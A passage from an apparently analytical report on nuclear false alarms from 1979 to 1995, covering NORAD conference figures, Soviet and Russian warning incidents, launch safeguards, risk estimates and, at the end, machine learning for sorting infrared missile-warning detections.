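Some people involved in the known alarms did not act as if they doubted the warning. SAC controllers alerted the bomber crews in June 1980, and Russian officers, by Devyanin's account, passed on the 1995 warning partly for fear of blame. They did not necessarily believe that an attack was under way, but they left it to others to establish that there was none.

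It is also hard to judge how reliable officers were. If an officer had mistaken a false alarm for an attack and this had led to a nuclear war, there might be no interviews or archives for historians to study. Historians who have a record to study could therefore expect to find no such disaster in it, whether officers had been reliable or lucky.

This problem is less serious for mistakes that others corrected. If an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack but somebody higher up had rejected the warning, the mistake would not have caused a war and could later have appeared in documents or memoirs. The small number of known cases is therefore some evidence that such mistakes were uncommon, though this evidence is weaker for the Soviet Union, where documents are scarce.

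Cases like the Vincennes avoid the problem, because investigators can study a fatal error when the damage is limited to one aircraft. But these cases are biased the other way, towards errors, because inquiries rarely follow when a warship's crew correctly identifies an airliner and lets it pass. The shoot-downs therefore show that trained crews can misread good data, but not how often they do.

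## How many false alarms are still unknown?

Historians probably know about every American false alarm of 1979 and 1980 that set aircraft moving, but they know about only some of the smaller ones. They know very little about later years. Nobody can give a total, because NORAD kept no records of false computer messages before June 1980, the published American figures cover only a few years, and the Soviet Union published none.

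### What the published figures count

Hart and Goldwater reported that from January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, 147 more to evaluate possible threats, and four threat assessment conferences. Marsh took a longer series of counts from an Air Force letter dated February 1984.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
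|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The two sources agree exactly for 1979, the only full year that both cover. It is unclear when NORAD stopped releasing these figures. Marsh's series ends with 1983, and Bowsher gave no number in his 1985 public testimony.

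Conferences on possible threats became about six times as frequent between 1977 and 1983, but the system was not necessarily getting worse. Marsh offers other reasons for the rise: new sensors were more sensitive and needed more testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

The zeros for 1981 to 1983 are also hard to interpret, because NORAD's procedure had changed. By 1985, Marsh wrote, if a computer displayed missiles but the sensor site reported no launch, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault before calling a threat assessment conference. An alarm like that of 3 June 1980 might therefore appear in the 1983 figures only as one of the 255 missile display conferences.

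None of these columns measures near misses, events in which some safeguards failed and the remaining ones prevented harm. A missile display conference is a safeguard, and in 1985 Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as a routine response to foreign missile launches. A busy month of Soviet tests could raise the number of conferences without any safeguard failing.

The figures also omit or understate some of the more worrying events. No account of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 mentions a conference, so the alarm probably isn't counted in any column. On 6 June bomber crews started their engines, but officers went no further than a missile display conference, which the figures count the same as one called over an ambiguous flash.

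The number of false alarms depends on the definition. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, whose model of accidental war Marsh criticised, counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which gives 255 for 1983. Marsh counted only threat assessment conferences, and there were none that year.

Her total of six false alarms from 1978 to 1980 leaves out the false alarm of 6 June 1980. It includes a conference about real Soviet missiles and two conferences in 1978 for which she gives no dates or specific causes. She wrote that in every case the sensor site had no indication of a launch, but in October 1979 a radar itself produced the false report, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union had launched missiles.

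### Two lesser-known conferences

An early-morning call on 3 October 1979 connected Odom to the conference about a rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar had detected. The radar, one of three on the West Coast, had reported the object as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) off Oregon. Detachment 2 of the 14th Missile Warning Squadron operated the radar, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

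Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described the call to Brzezinski later that day. (The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.) He wrote that the NMCC's duty officer should technically have started a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

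The phrase "high confidence" made the call more alarming than the evidence justified. Odom heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system", which is a judgement about the equipment, not about whether an attack is under way. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's account of the test data that leaked on 5 March 1980, NORAD rated its confidence in the system and its confidence in the warning separately.

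A radar can work perfectly and still be tracking debris rather than a missile. A few weeks before Odom's call, the PARCS radar reported a track with "high confidence". Odom wrote that the track was accurate, but the object was something else falling out of orbit.

The conference about the Soviet test launch near the Kuril Islands appears under two dates because it began at 21:32 on 14 March 1980 in Washington, when it was already 15 March in Greenwich. According to Odom, SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started rolling at 21:32. The conference ended five minutes later, after officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

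Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided calling the conference but were prudent to call it. His memorandum mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. He may have meant only the missiles that officers were still tracking when the conference began, but neither source explains the difference.

GAO listed five threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980 instead of four because it included the alarm of 6 June 1980. The Air Force counted only two for 1980, which is further evidence that including the June alarm was a mistake. GAO also blamed the Mount Hebo radar for the alarm of 15 March, but its own list connects that alarm with the Soviet launch and the radar with the alarm of 3 October.

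GAO's auditors had NORAD's documents and compared their data with Senate and Air Force reports. If they could confuse events less than two years old, accounts written from memory decades later deserve even more caution.

### How the alarms became public

The public knows about the American alarms from press leaks, official reports and documents that archives released decades later. The table covers the known events from September 1979 to June 1980.

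| Event | Highest conference | Reaction of forces | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARCS track, about September 1979 | Not stated | None mentioned | Odom's memorandum, released in 2013 |
| Mount Hebo track, 3 October 1979 | Threat assessment | None mentioned | Senate report of October 1980 |
| Simulated attack, 9 November 1979 | Threat assessment | Fighters and the president's command post took off | Press, within days |
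| Test data, 5 and 6 March 1980 | Missile display | None | Memoranda declassified later |
| Soviet test, 14 March 1980 | Threat assessment | SAC changed its readiness | Senate report of October 1980 |
| False numbers, 28 May 1980 | None mentioned | None | Brown's memorandum, published in 2012 |
| False numbers, 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment | Bomber crews started engines; a command post took off | Press, within days |
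| False numbers, 6 June 1980 | Missile display | Bomber crews started engines | Press, within days |

The alarms that drew the most visible reactions reached the press quickly. The *Washington Post* reported the alarm of 3 June on 6 June, the day the fault recurred. But publicity did not depend only on how forces reacted. Hart and Goldwater listed the March 1980 conference without mentioning that SAC had changed its readiness, which Odom's memorandum records.

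On 7 June 1980 Brown advised Carter to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". His memorandum, written for the Department of Defense, also described the alarm of 28 May. That alarm stayed secret until the National Security Archive published a censored copy of the memorandum almost 32 years later.

Later releases added detail about Odom's role. In 2020 the National Security Archive published his brief note on the June 1980 conference call, and in 2022 it posted Carter Library records about his October 1979 call and other conferences.

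### The case for secrecy

Arguing against publicity, Brown wrote to Carter that control of the nuclear forces was essential to deterrence, so the government had to avoid more incidents that would weaken American confidence in the system or Soviet perceptions of it. If Soviet leaders believed that American officers no longer trusted their warnings, they might expect a slow response to a surprise attack.

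Details of the alarms could also have helped an attacker directly, though Brown did not make this argument. His memorandum showed that SAC alerted its crews in less than two minutes and that one small computer had put false numbers on the screens of three command posts.

These were good reasons to withhold technical details in 1980, but they were much weaker in 2012. The Soviet Union no longer existed and the Air Force had replaced the computers. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, criticised the Pentagon for still censoring the memorandum on national security grounds. It noted that the State Department had been far more willing to release its papers on the alarms.

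Secrecy also did little to reassure the Soviet Union, because its leaders had learned of the main alarms from the press. In June 1980 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the latest ones with the American ambassador in Moscow. Dobrynin then asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie replied that false signals would not create a danger of war, because human judgement would intervene. He could have made a stronger case by describing the repairs in detail.

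Podvig argues that secrecy also limits learning inside the military, because people in one part of the nuclear forces may never hear what went wrong in another. For example, an officer who runs tests at a radar station can't learn from a mistake made at a satellite station unless somebody tells him about it.

### Soviet alarms known from memoirs

Podvig's 2025 paper takes two lesser-known Soviet false alarms from the memoirs and semi-official histories that have appeared since the 1990s.

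On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the commander ran the site's combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

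In March 1979 the system processed an American missile trajectory that operators used for calibration as a real one. Neither alarm led the Soviet Union to start its retaliatory launch procedure.

Both alarms resemble the one at NORAD in November 1979, in which test data also passed for a real attack. Less than two years before Brezhnev complained to Carter about that alarm, his own General Staff had received a similar false warning. When Shulman asked whether Americans would not worry if they heard of such an alert in the Soviet Union, one had already happened there. It is not known whether Brezhnev knew of it.

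Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known. This is plausible, because a serious alarm involved several command centres and often an inquiry, so many people could later have described it. But the American record gives some reason for doubt. Alarms during a crisis are among the most dangerous, yet the National Security Archive notes that NORAD's false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained virtually unknown for many years.

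### The night-time call to Brzezinski

One of the best-known stories about the American alarms may combine several events. In his 1996 memoir, Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski asked him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

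Gates blamed exercise tapes mistakenly loaded into the computer. That detail points to November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012, but most of the other details fit 3 June 1980 better.

| Detail in Gates's account | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Call at 3 a.m. | Alarm probably in the morning, shortly before 9 a.m. | Threat assessment conference from about 2:50 to 2:58 a.m. |
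| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | More than 200 SLBMs, and 1,400 missiles in all | 200 SLBMs, then 2,020 ICBMs, on SAC's display |
| SAC's planes | No higher alert for nuclear forces, according to Brown | Bomber crews started their engines |
| Exercise tapes | Test data on the live display | A faulty circuit |

The Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980 but attributes it to software that simulated an attack, which caused the November 1979 alarm, not the June one.

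Odom's papers raise a more basic doubt about whether he called Brzezinski at all. He wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night", and described it as eerie. If the note was for Brzezinski, to whom he normally reported, that would have been a strange thing to write after waking him three times that night. In October 1979, Odom had sat through a threat assessment conference without calling Brzezinski, and told him about it afterwards in a memorandum.

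Brzezinski may have combined Odom's account of the frightening October call, the numbers and hour of the June alarm, and the cause that newspapers gave for the November one into one story. This is a guess, and Odom could have telephoned him in June without recording it. But Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it at least 15 years after the events, while Odom wrote within hours or days. Until somebody finds a record made at the time of the call, the story is weak evidence about what the White House did and should not be counted as a separate alarm.

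### What is missing

False computer messages are probably the largest gap in the American record. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD began to link its warning systems into one network in 1972. NORAD's spokesmen estimated two or three false messages a year, which would mean about 16 to 24 between 1972 and June 1980. The real number could be quite different, because NORAD changed its computers during those years. Most of these errors may have been as brief as the one on 28 May, but nobody can check this without records.

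Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of events on both.

Hart and Goldwater's public report describes five of the events in the table above. Odom's released papers mention the same five and the PARCS track, which makes six. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of shared events gives an estimate of 5 × 6 ÷ 5, or six events in all. But the table already contains nine, counting the separate events of 5 and 6 March. The method fails here because it works only if the lists are independent, and both Odom and the senators were more likely to hear about serious alarms than small ones. Their lists therefore overlap more than independent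 lists would, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

The only events on neither list are the two leaks of test data in March 1980 and the alarm of 28 May, all minor events to which forces did not react. Decades of further releases have added small alarms and new details about large ones, but no new alarm from 1979 or 1980 that set aircraft moving. This is good evidence that the public record of serious alarms in those two years is nearly complete.

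The same reasoning does not apply to other periods. Many of the most detailed papers come from Carter's presidency, so alarms from the late 1970s are easier to find than those from the decades before or after. Officers called all six of the threat assessment conferences in Marsh's table between 1978 and 1980, which suggests that those years really were unusual. But procedure changed after 1980, so the comparison with later years is unreliable.

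Podvig describes no false missile warning in Russia after January 1995. The system may have improved, or officers who know of later alarms may not have written about them. Other nuclear-armed states have published nothing comparable to the American conference figures.

Better evidence may already exist for the United States, since Hart and Goldwater implied that NORAD began recording false computer messages after the alarms of June 1980. Those records could show how often the computers sent false warnings after the repairs, but NORAD has not made them public.

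## How close did the alarms come to causing a launch?

No published account of the alarms between 1979 and 1995 describes anyone ordering a nuclear launch. In each case, several safeguards were still in place when officers ended the alarm. It is harder to say how strong those safeguards were, and whether they would have prevented a launch in a crisis.

How close an alarm came to causing a launch depends on both the number of safeguards left and their strength. If three remain and each independently fails one time in ten, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. A single safeguard that fails one time in 10,000 gives ten times better protection. A crisis could also weaken all the safeguards at once by making people readier to believe in an attack. If each of the three then failed half the time, the chance that all three fail would rise to 1 in 8.

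All the main alarms were near misses. Analysts who disagree about the danger disagree mostly about how reliable the remaining safeguards were.

### How far the American alarms went

A false alarm could normally have led to an American missile launch only by passing through these steps.

| Step | Alarms that ended here |
|---|---|
| False missiles on a command post's display | 28 May 1980 |
| Missile display conference | 6 June 1980 |
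| Threat assessment conference | 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 |
| NORAD reports high confidence that an attack is under way | None |
| Missile attack conference with the president | None |
| The president orders a launch | None |
| Crews verify the order and fire | None |

Hart and Goldwater could confirm that no missile attack conferences had been held, but only up to October 1980. Podvig, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), thinks there have probably been none since.

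The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were far from meeting the conditions for a missile attack conference, because no satellite or radar had detected anything. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that officers usually convened a threat assessment conference when a radar confirmed a satellite's detection. In normal times, they convened a missile attack conference only if NORAD reported high confidence, which required confirmation from more than one radar system.

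Officers normally convened a threat assessment conference only after a sensor had detected something. In the two alarms, they convened one because of what computers displayed, although no sensor had detected anything. A check that should have stopped such alarms earlier therefore failed twice in seven months.

Podvig concludes from the June 1980 case that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see sensor data that showed no attack, he writes, but still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He blames the assumption behind the checklists that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. The case is good evidence that officers can follow procedure despite their doubts when the next step is easy to take and easy to reverse, such as starting engines or calling a conference. It is weaker evidence about a launch, which needed the president's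 order and, under the normal rules, real detections.

Another safeguard was that NORAD judged the warning while SAC controlled the forces that would have responded. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one command should do both and found nobody in favour, although the question had received little formal study. They recommended keeping the two responsibilities separate.

### How far the Soviet and Russian alarms went

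The fullest recent account of the Soviet procedure is in Podvig's 2025 paper for Nuclear Crises Revisited, a project of Harvard's Managing the Atom programme. He thinks Russia has probably kept the same basic procedure.

| Step | Alarms that ended here |
|---|---|
| The warning system gives an alarm, and command centres assess it | January 1995, on Podvig's reading |
| The General Staff receives the alarm | September 1983, probably |
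| The leaders hold a conference call | January 1995, if Yeltsin's account is true |
| The leaders issue the preliminary command | None |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil | None |
| The leaders issue the launch order | None |

The preliminary command was a physical safeguard as well as a formality. In peacetime, the equipment that controlled the missiles could not carry out a launch order until the preliminary command brought it into working condition. Podvig says the threshold for issuing this command was not prohibitively high, because the command did not launch anything. Soviet leaders might therefore have issued it in response to a convincing false alarm, which would have removed one safeguard.

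It would also have given a reserve command post the authority to order a launch under certain conditions. Officers there had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that they had lost both the country's leaders and the General Staff's command post. They could then use Perimeter, a system of command missiles that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the silos. The National Security Archive suggests that Perimeter may have kept human safeguards to a minimum, but according to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic version in the 1980s, it lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. A false alarm alone could not have met the conditions for a launch order, because there would have been no explosions.

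Podvig also reports, from an interview, that the system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This target does not help to estimate the risk from false alarms, which is that the leaders themselves would order a launch by mistake.

### Would either side have fired before warheads landed?

A false alarm is most dangerous if leaders are willing to fire on a warning alone, an option that American war plans include. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), objected that this option forces leaders to decide within minutes, using data from error-prone sensors. A president can instead wait to see whether warheads land. But according to the National Security Archive, Blair thought the option weakened the older safeguard of confirming that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already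 occurred.

Analysts use similar names for policies that differ greatly in how much evidence they require.

| Term | Used by | Evidence required before firing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Barrett and colleagues | Detection by satellites or by radars |
| Launch under attack | Barrett and colleagues | Detection by both satellites and radars |
| Launch from under attack | Podvig, for the Soviet Union | Nuclear explosions on home soil, with more warheads still on their way |

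Under either of the policies that Barrett and colleagues describe, a country would launch its missiles before any warhead had exploded. They estimated that requiring warning from both kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) in an ICBM attack would cut the time for an informed decision from about 20 minutes to 15 for American leaders, and from 16 to 11 for Russian leaders. In an SLBM attack, it would leave effectively no time in either country. A president facing the SLBM warnings of November 1979 or June 1980 would therefore have had to either trust one kind of sensor or wait, because insisting on both would have left almost no chance to fire before the supposed impact.

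Podvig argues that Soviet leaders had good reasons to wait for explosions. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ICBMs in their silos. Soviet radars were on Soviet territory and would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. The planned retaliation also needed only a small part of the force. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union strengthened its forces so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

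In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had both come to rely on firing before enemy warheads landed, because neither trusted its command system to survive the first explosions. If he was right, Soviet leaders in September 1983 might have had to decide within minutes whether to launch, without being able to wait for more evidence.

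Both sides accept that the Soviet Union could have fired on a warning, and Podvig himself says the system technically allowed it. They disagree about what leaders intended, and few documents exist to settle that. Podvig's account explains why the Soviet Union separated the preliminary command from the launch order and spent so much on hardened silos. But waiting may not have been an absolute rule. Barrett and colleagues quote a 2001 book, edited by Podvig, which says that Russian leaders in a crisis could consider striking first after an attack on key parts of their warning or command system.

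If Podvig is right, the alarms of 1983 and 1995 could hardly have caused a launch, because no warhead was going to explode. In Blair's view, the remaining safeguards were the judgement of the General Staff and the leaders and, in 1983, the radars, which after about a quarter of an hour would have shown no incoming missiles. Podvig's view is better supported for these two cases, but it rests largely on memoirs, interviews and descriptions of how the procedure should work, which cannot show how leaders would have behaved when frightened.

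The old policy is also a poor guide to the present. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. A 2024 revision widened this to include a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, but says a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

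### Safeguards or luck?

The officials closest to the American alarms denied that they had posed any serious danger. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that sending crews to their bombers does not automatically lead to an attack, because senior civilian and military leaders control many further steps. Brown similarly reassured Carter, citing the role of the people who interpret the warnings.

Neither argument deals with how the other side might have reacted. In June 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction if Soviet officers detected it. One unnamed official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do", according to the National Security Archive. There is no good evidence that Soviet forces reacted to the alarms of 1979 or 1980. But the safeguards Brown described were American, and he could not guarantee how Soviet officers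 would interpret bombers preparing for take-off.

Bowsher's statement that American forces came "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" may only appear to contradict the senators. He was talking about the reactions of forces, which could mean bombers taking off, while the senators were talking about nuclear war. Bomber crews had their engines running on both days in June, so a premature take-off was close. Bowsher did not explain the phrase in public.

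According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objects that the same false alarms might have led officers to launch bombers, or do something worse, if a Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time or if relations with Moscow had been very tense. The published figures give a rough idea of how likely such coincidences were.

In 1979 officers held 78 missile display conferences on possible threats. If each detection remained ambiguous for five minutes, the chance that one would overlap with a 33-minute false alarm was about 1 in 180. Most of these detections would not have looked much like an attack. A test like the one of March 1980, with a threat fan that included part of North America, occurred only once in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater covered. The chance that such a test would overlap with a false alarm was about 1 in 20,000. An overlap on 3 June would have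 been a bad coincidence, because SAC's display began with only two SLBMs, and real detections of a few missiles could have seemed to confirm them. The satellites would still not have shown the 2,020 ICBMs that appeared on the display afterwards. Podvig adds that coincidences may be more common than people realise, since some come to light only later, if at all.

A false alarm during a crisis is the more serious possibility. Suppose that the United States and Russia have one severe crisis every 50 years, lasting about three weeks. A false alarm at a random time then has about a 1 in 850 chance of falling within a crisis. How much this adds to the danger depends on how well the safeguards work in calm periods.

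| Chance that a false alarm causes a launch in a calm period | Same chance in a crisis | Share of the total risk that comes from crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 8 | 99% |

These chances are invented, but they show how Brown and Sagan could both be right. If the safeguards were as good in calm periods as Brown believed, nearly all the danger would come during crises, and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 provide almost no evidence about how the safeguards would work then. False alarms are also probably more likely in a crisis, because forces move and sensors get more attention. NORAD had false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

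Scholars also disagree about how much luck has mattered in nuclear close calls generally. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He concluded that the people in charge had almost always been careful and that luck does not explain why none of the events led to nuclear war. Pelopidas (2017) argued that scholars and officials underrate luck and therefore overestimate how well anyone can control a nuclear crisis. A 2014 report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a series of disturbing close calls and credits individual decisions with preventing disaster. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites Tertrais and the Chatham House report as opposing views of the same history.

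The disagreement is partly about what counts as luck. One reasonable test is whether the outcome would have changed if something outside anyone's control had been different. In June 1980, the sensor data contradicted the false display because engineers had deliberately given SAC and the NMCC separate data, so that was not luck. For the warning system, it was luck that the alarm did not come during a crisis, because NORAD had no control over that. In 1983, it was luck that a software specialist was on duty, but this changed the outcome only if his superiors would have believed a mistaken report.

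On this test, luck played a small part in the American alarms and probably a larger one in 1983. This favors Tertrais's account of what happened. But none of the alarms tested the safeguards in a severe crisis, so Pelopidas has the better case against treating them as proof that people would control the next one.

In a 2025 paper, Podvig takes a position between the two. He considers the danger of 1983 somewhat exaggerated and gives most of the credit to the Soviet policy of waiting and the expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis. But he argues that technical and organisational measures cannot remove the danger entirely. He wrote that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. In such conditions, the expectation that let officers dismiss past alarms would reassure them less.

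The most alarming claims concern 1995 and have the least support. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes the arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione, who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake". He believed that officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. It also quotes a 2018 Russian newspaper article, according to which Yeltsin had the option to retaliate but did not hurry. Neither quotation includes a source for any such conversation between Yeltsin and his officers.

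### What the absence of a launch proves

Both sides of the debate sometimes appeal to the fact that no false alarm has caused a launch. A short calculation shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that every comparable alarm has the same chance, p, of causing a launch. The chance that n alarms in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make this run of harmless alarms only 5 per cent likely:

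p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Comparable alarms without a launch | Upper bound on the chance of a launch per alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the alarms of November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 are treated as comparable, the absence of a launch in all four gives an upper bound of 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, on the chance that such an alarm would cause one. The actual risk was surely far lower, but four harmless outcomes are too few to rule out a very high risk. Adding hundreds of routine conferences would lower the bound, although most of those were too easy to resolve to be comparable.

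Showing from outcomes alone that the chance of a serious false alarm leading to a launch is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 such alarms without a launch. Marsh's figures show six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. At that rate, reaching 3,000 would take about 3,500 years. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for years instead of alarms. There was no mistaken nuclear war between the two countries in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which puts the upper bound on the chance of one at 8 per cent a year. A more precise estimate requires evidence about the safeguards themselves.

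### Estimating the annual risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to do this with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They considered three triggers: a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a lesser alarm that officers fail to resolve during a crisis, and a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles a missile strike. For each trigger, they multiplied its yearly rate by the chance that every later safeguard fails, and then added the results:

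Rate of mistaken launches = sum over triggers of (rate of trigger × chance that each safeguard fails)

They treated the triggers as independent events with constant average rates. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is then 1 − e^(−rate), which is almost equal to the rate when the rate is small.

Few of the inputs were known precisely, so they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

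| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences over false alarms | None or two a year | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Severe US-Russian crises | Most likely 2 per century, at most 6 | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to resolve a lesser alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
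| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in a calm period | 1 in 3 on average | One case, January 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

In the model, the time available for a decision strongly affects whether an alarm is resolved before that time runs out. The chance that a lesser alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time to resolve one. If y is 3.5 minutes, about 40 per cent of SLBM alarms would still be unresolved after 3.25 minutes, when American leaders would run out of time. For ICBM alarms, which allow about 20 minutes, the figure is 0.3 per cent.

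The June 2013 preprint gives two sets of results because analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever launch on a false alarm outside a crisis.

| Annual chance of a mistaken launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The highest value in the range is 350 times the lowest, which reflects how little is known. A few very pessimistic combinations of inputs pull the mean above the median.

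The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch after a top-level false alarm. Barrett and colleagues had almost no evidence about this, so they began by treating every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The average estimate after n cases without a launch is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 2 with no cases and 1 in 3 after one case.

The annual risk can be roughly estimated from the American figures, which average 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year. Two similar countries would hold about 1.7 a year, or about 63 in 37 years. If none of those went to the top level, the same formula gives a 1 in 65 chance that the next one will, which implies 0.026 top-level false alarms a year. Multiplying by 1 in 3 gives an annual risk of about 0.9 per cent. This is close to the 1 per cent that the model attributes to calm periods, which is half of its 2 per cent mean.

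Halving the number of conferences would barely change the result, because each conference would then have nearly twice the estimated chance of reaching the highest level. The result for calm periods therefore depends mostly on the length of the record and the assumed 1 in 3, and hardly at all on the false-alarm figures. Barrett and colleagues noticed a milder form of this effect in their own tests.

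The one case behind the 1 in 3 is also in doubt. If the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, the model has no cases to draw on, and the assumed chance of a launch rises to 1 in 2. The rough estimate would then rise by half, to about 1.3 per cent a year, because an alarm was less serious than the model assumed. Baum, one of the three, was more cautious in a 2019 article that Russia Matters quotes, writing that the rocket had "allegedly" led Yeltsin to consider a launch.

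Barrett and colleagues also assume that the Russian system works much like the American one. If Russian leaders in fact wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the Russian share of the risk from ordinary false alarms would be close to zero. But the researchers warn that they may have underestimated the total risk, because they could not include every way the systems might fail.

Barrett and colleagues also compared their result with an estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, who put the risk that deterrence fails for any reason at around 1 per cent a year. The similarity is weak support for either figure, because Hellman was estimating a broader risk and they had taken their crisis rate from him.

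Barrett and colleagues advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. One trend in their model is that the risk falls when officers have more time to recognise a false alarm. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, for example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. But each side would need a way to verify where the other's submarines were, and a country that broke the agreement could exploit the other's trust to prepare a surprise attack at short range.

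## What is machine learning used for in missile warning today?

The main known use of machine learning in missile warning is sorting infrared detections, and no public source confirms that even this software is in daily use. Machine learning programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The US Space Force, which now runs the American warning satellites, has paid for a program of this kind and tested it on past detections. The rest of the public evidence consists of development projects, a request for bids and speeches by senior officers.

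| Task | Most advanced public example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying launches | Software that separates false tracks from real ones | Funded and tested; due in service in 2025, but unconfirmed |
| Tracking and predicting trajectories | Algorithms for following dim targets | In development when last described |
| Combining data from many sensors | Software that turns mixed data into scored alerts | Proposed; bids were due in September 2026 |
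| Summarising the situation for commanders | Decision aids | Senior officers want them, but have named no product for missile warning |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present American system as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and operators still interpreting the warnings.

### Sorting infrared detections

In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the series in use during the alarms of 1979 and 1980 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), was already in service. Its scanning sensor is three times as sensitive as the older satellites' sensors and scans each place twice as often (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space-Based Infrared System*).

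John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNet in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined as one moving object. A false track is not a false alarm, because an operator can dismiss it long before anyone believes the country is under attack.

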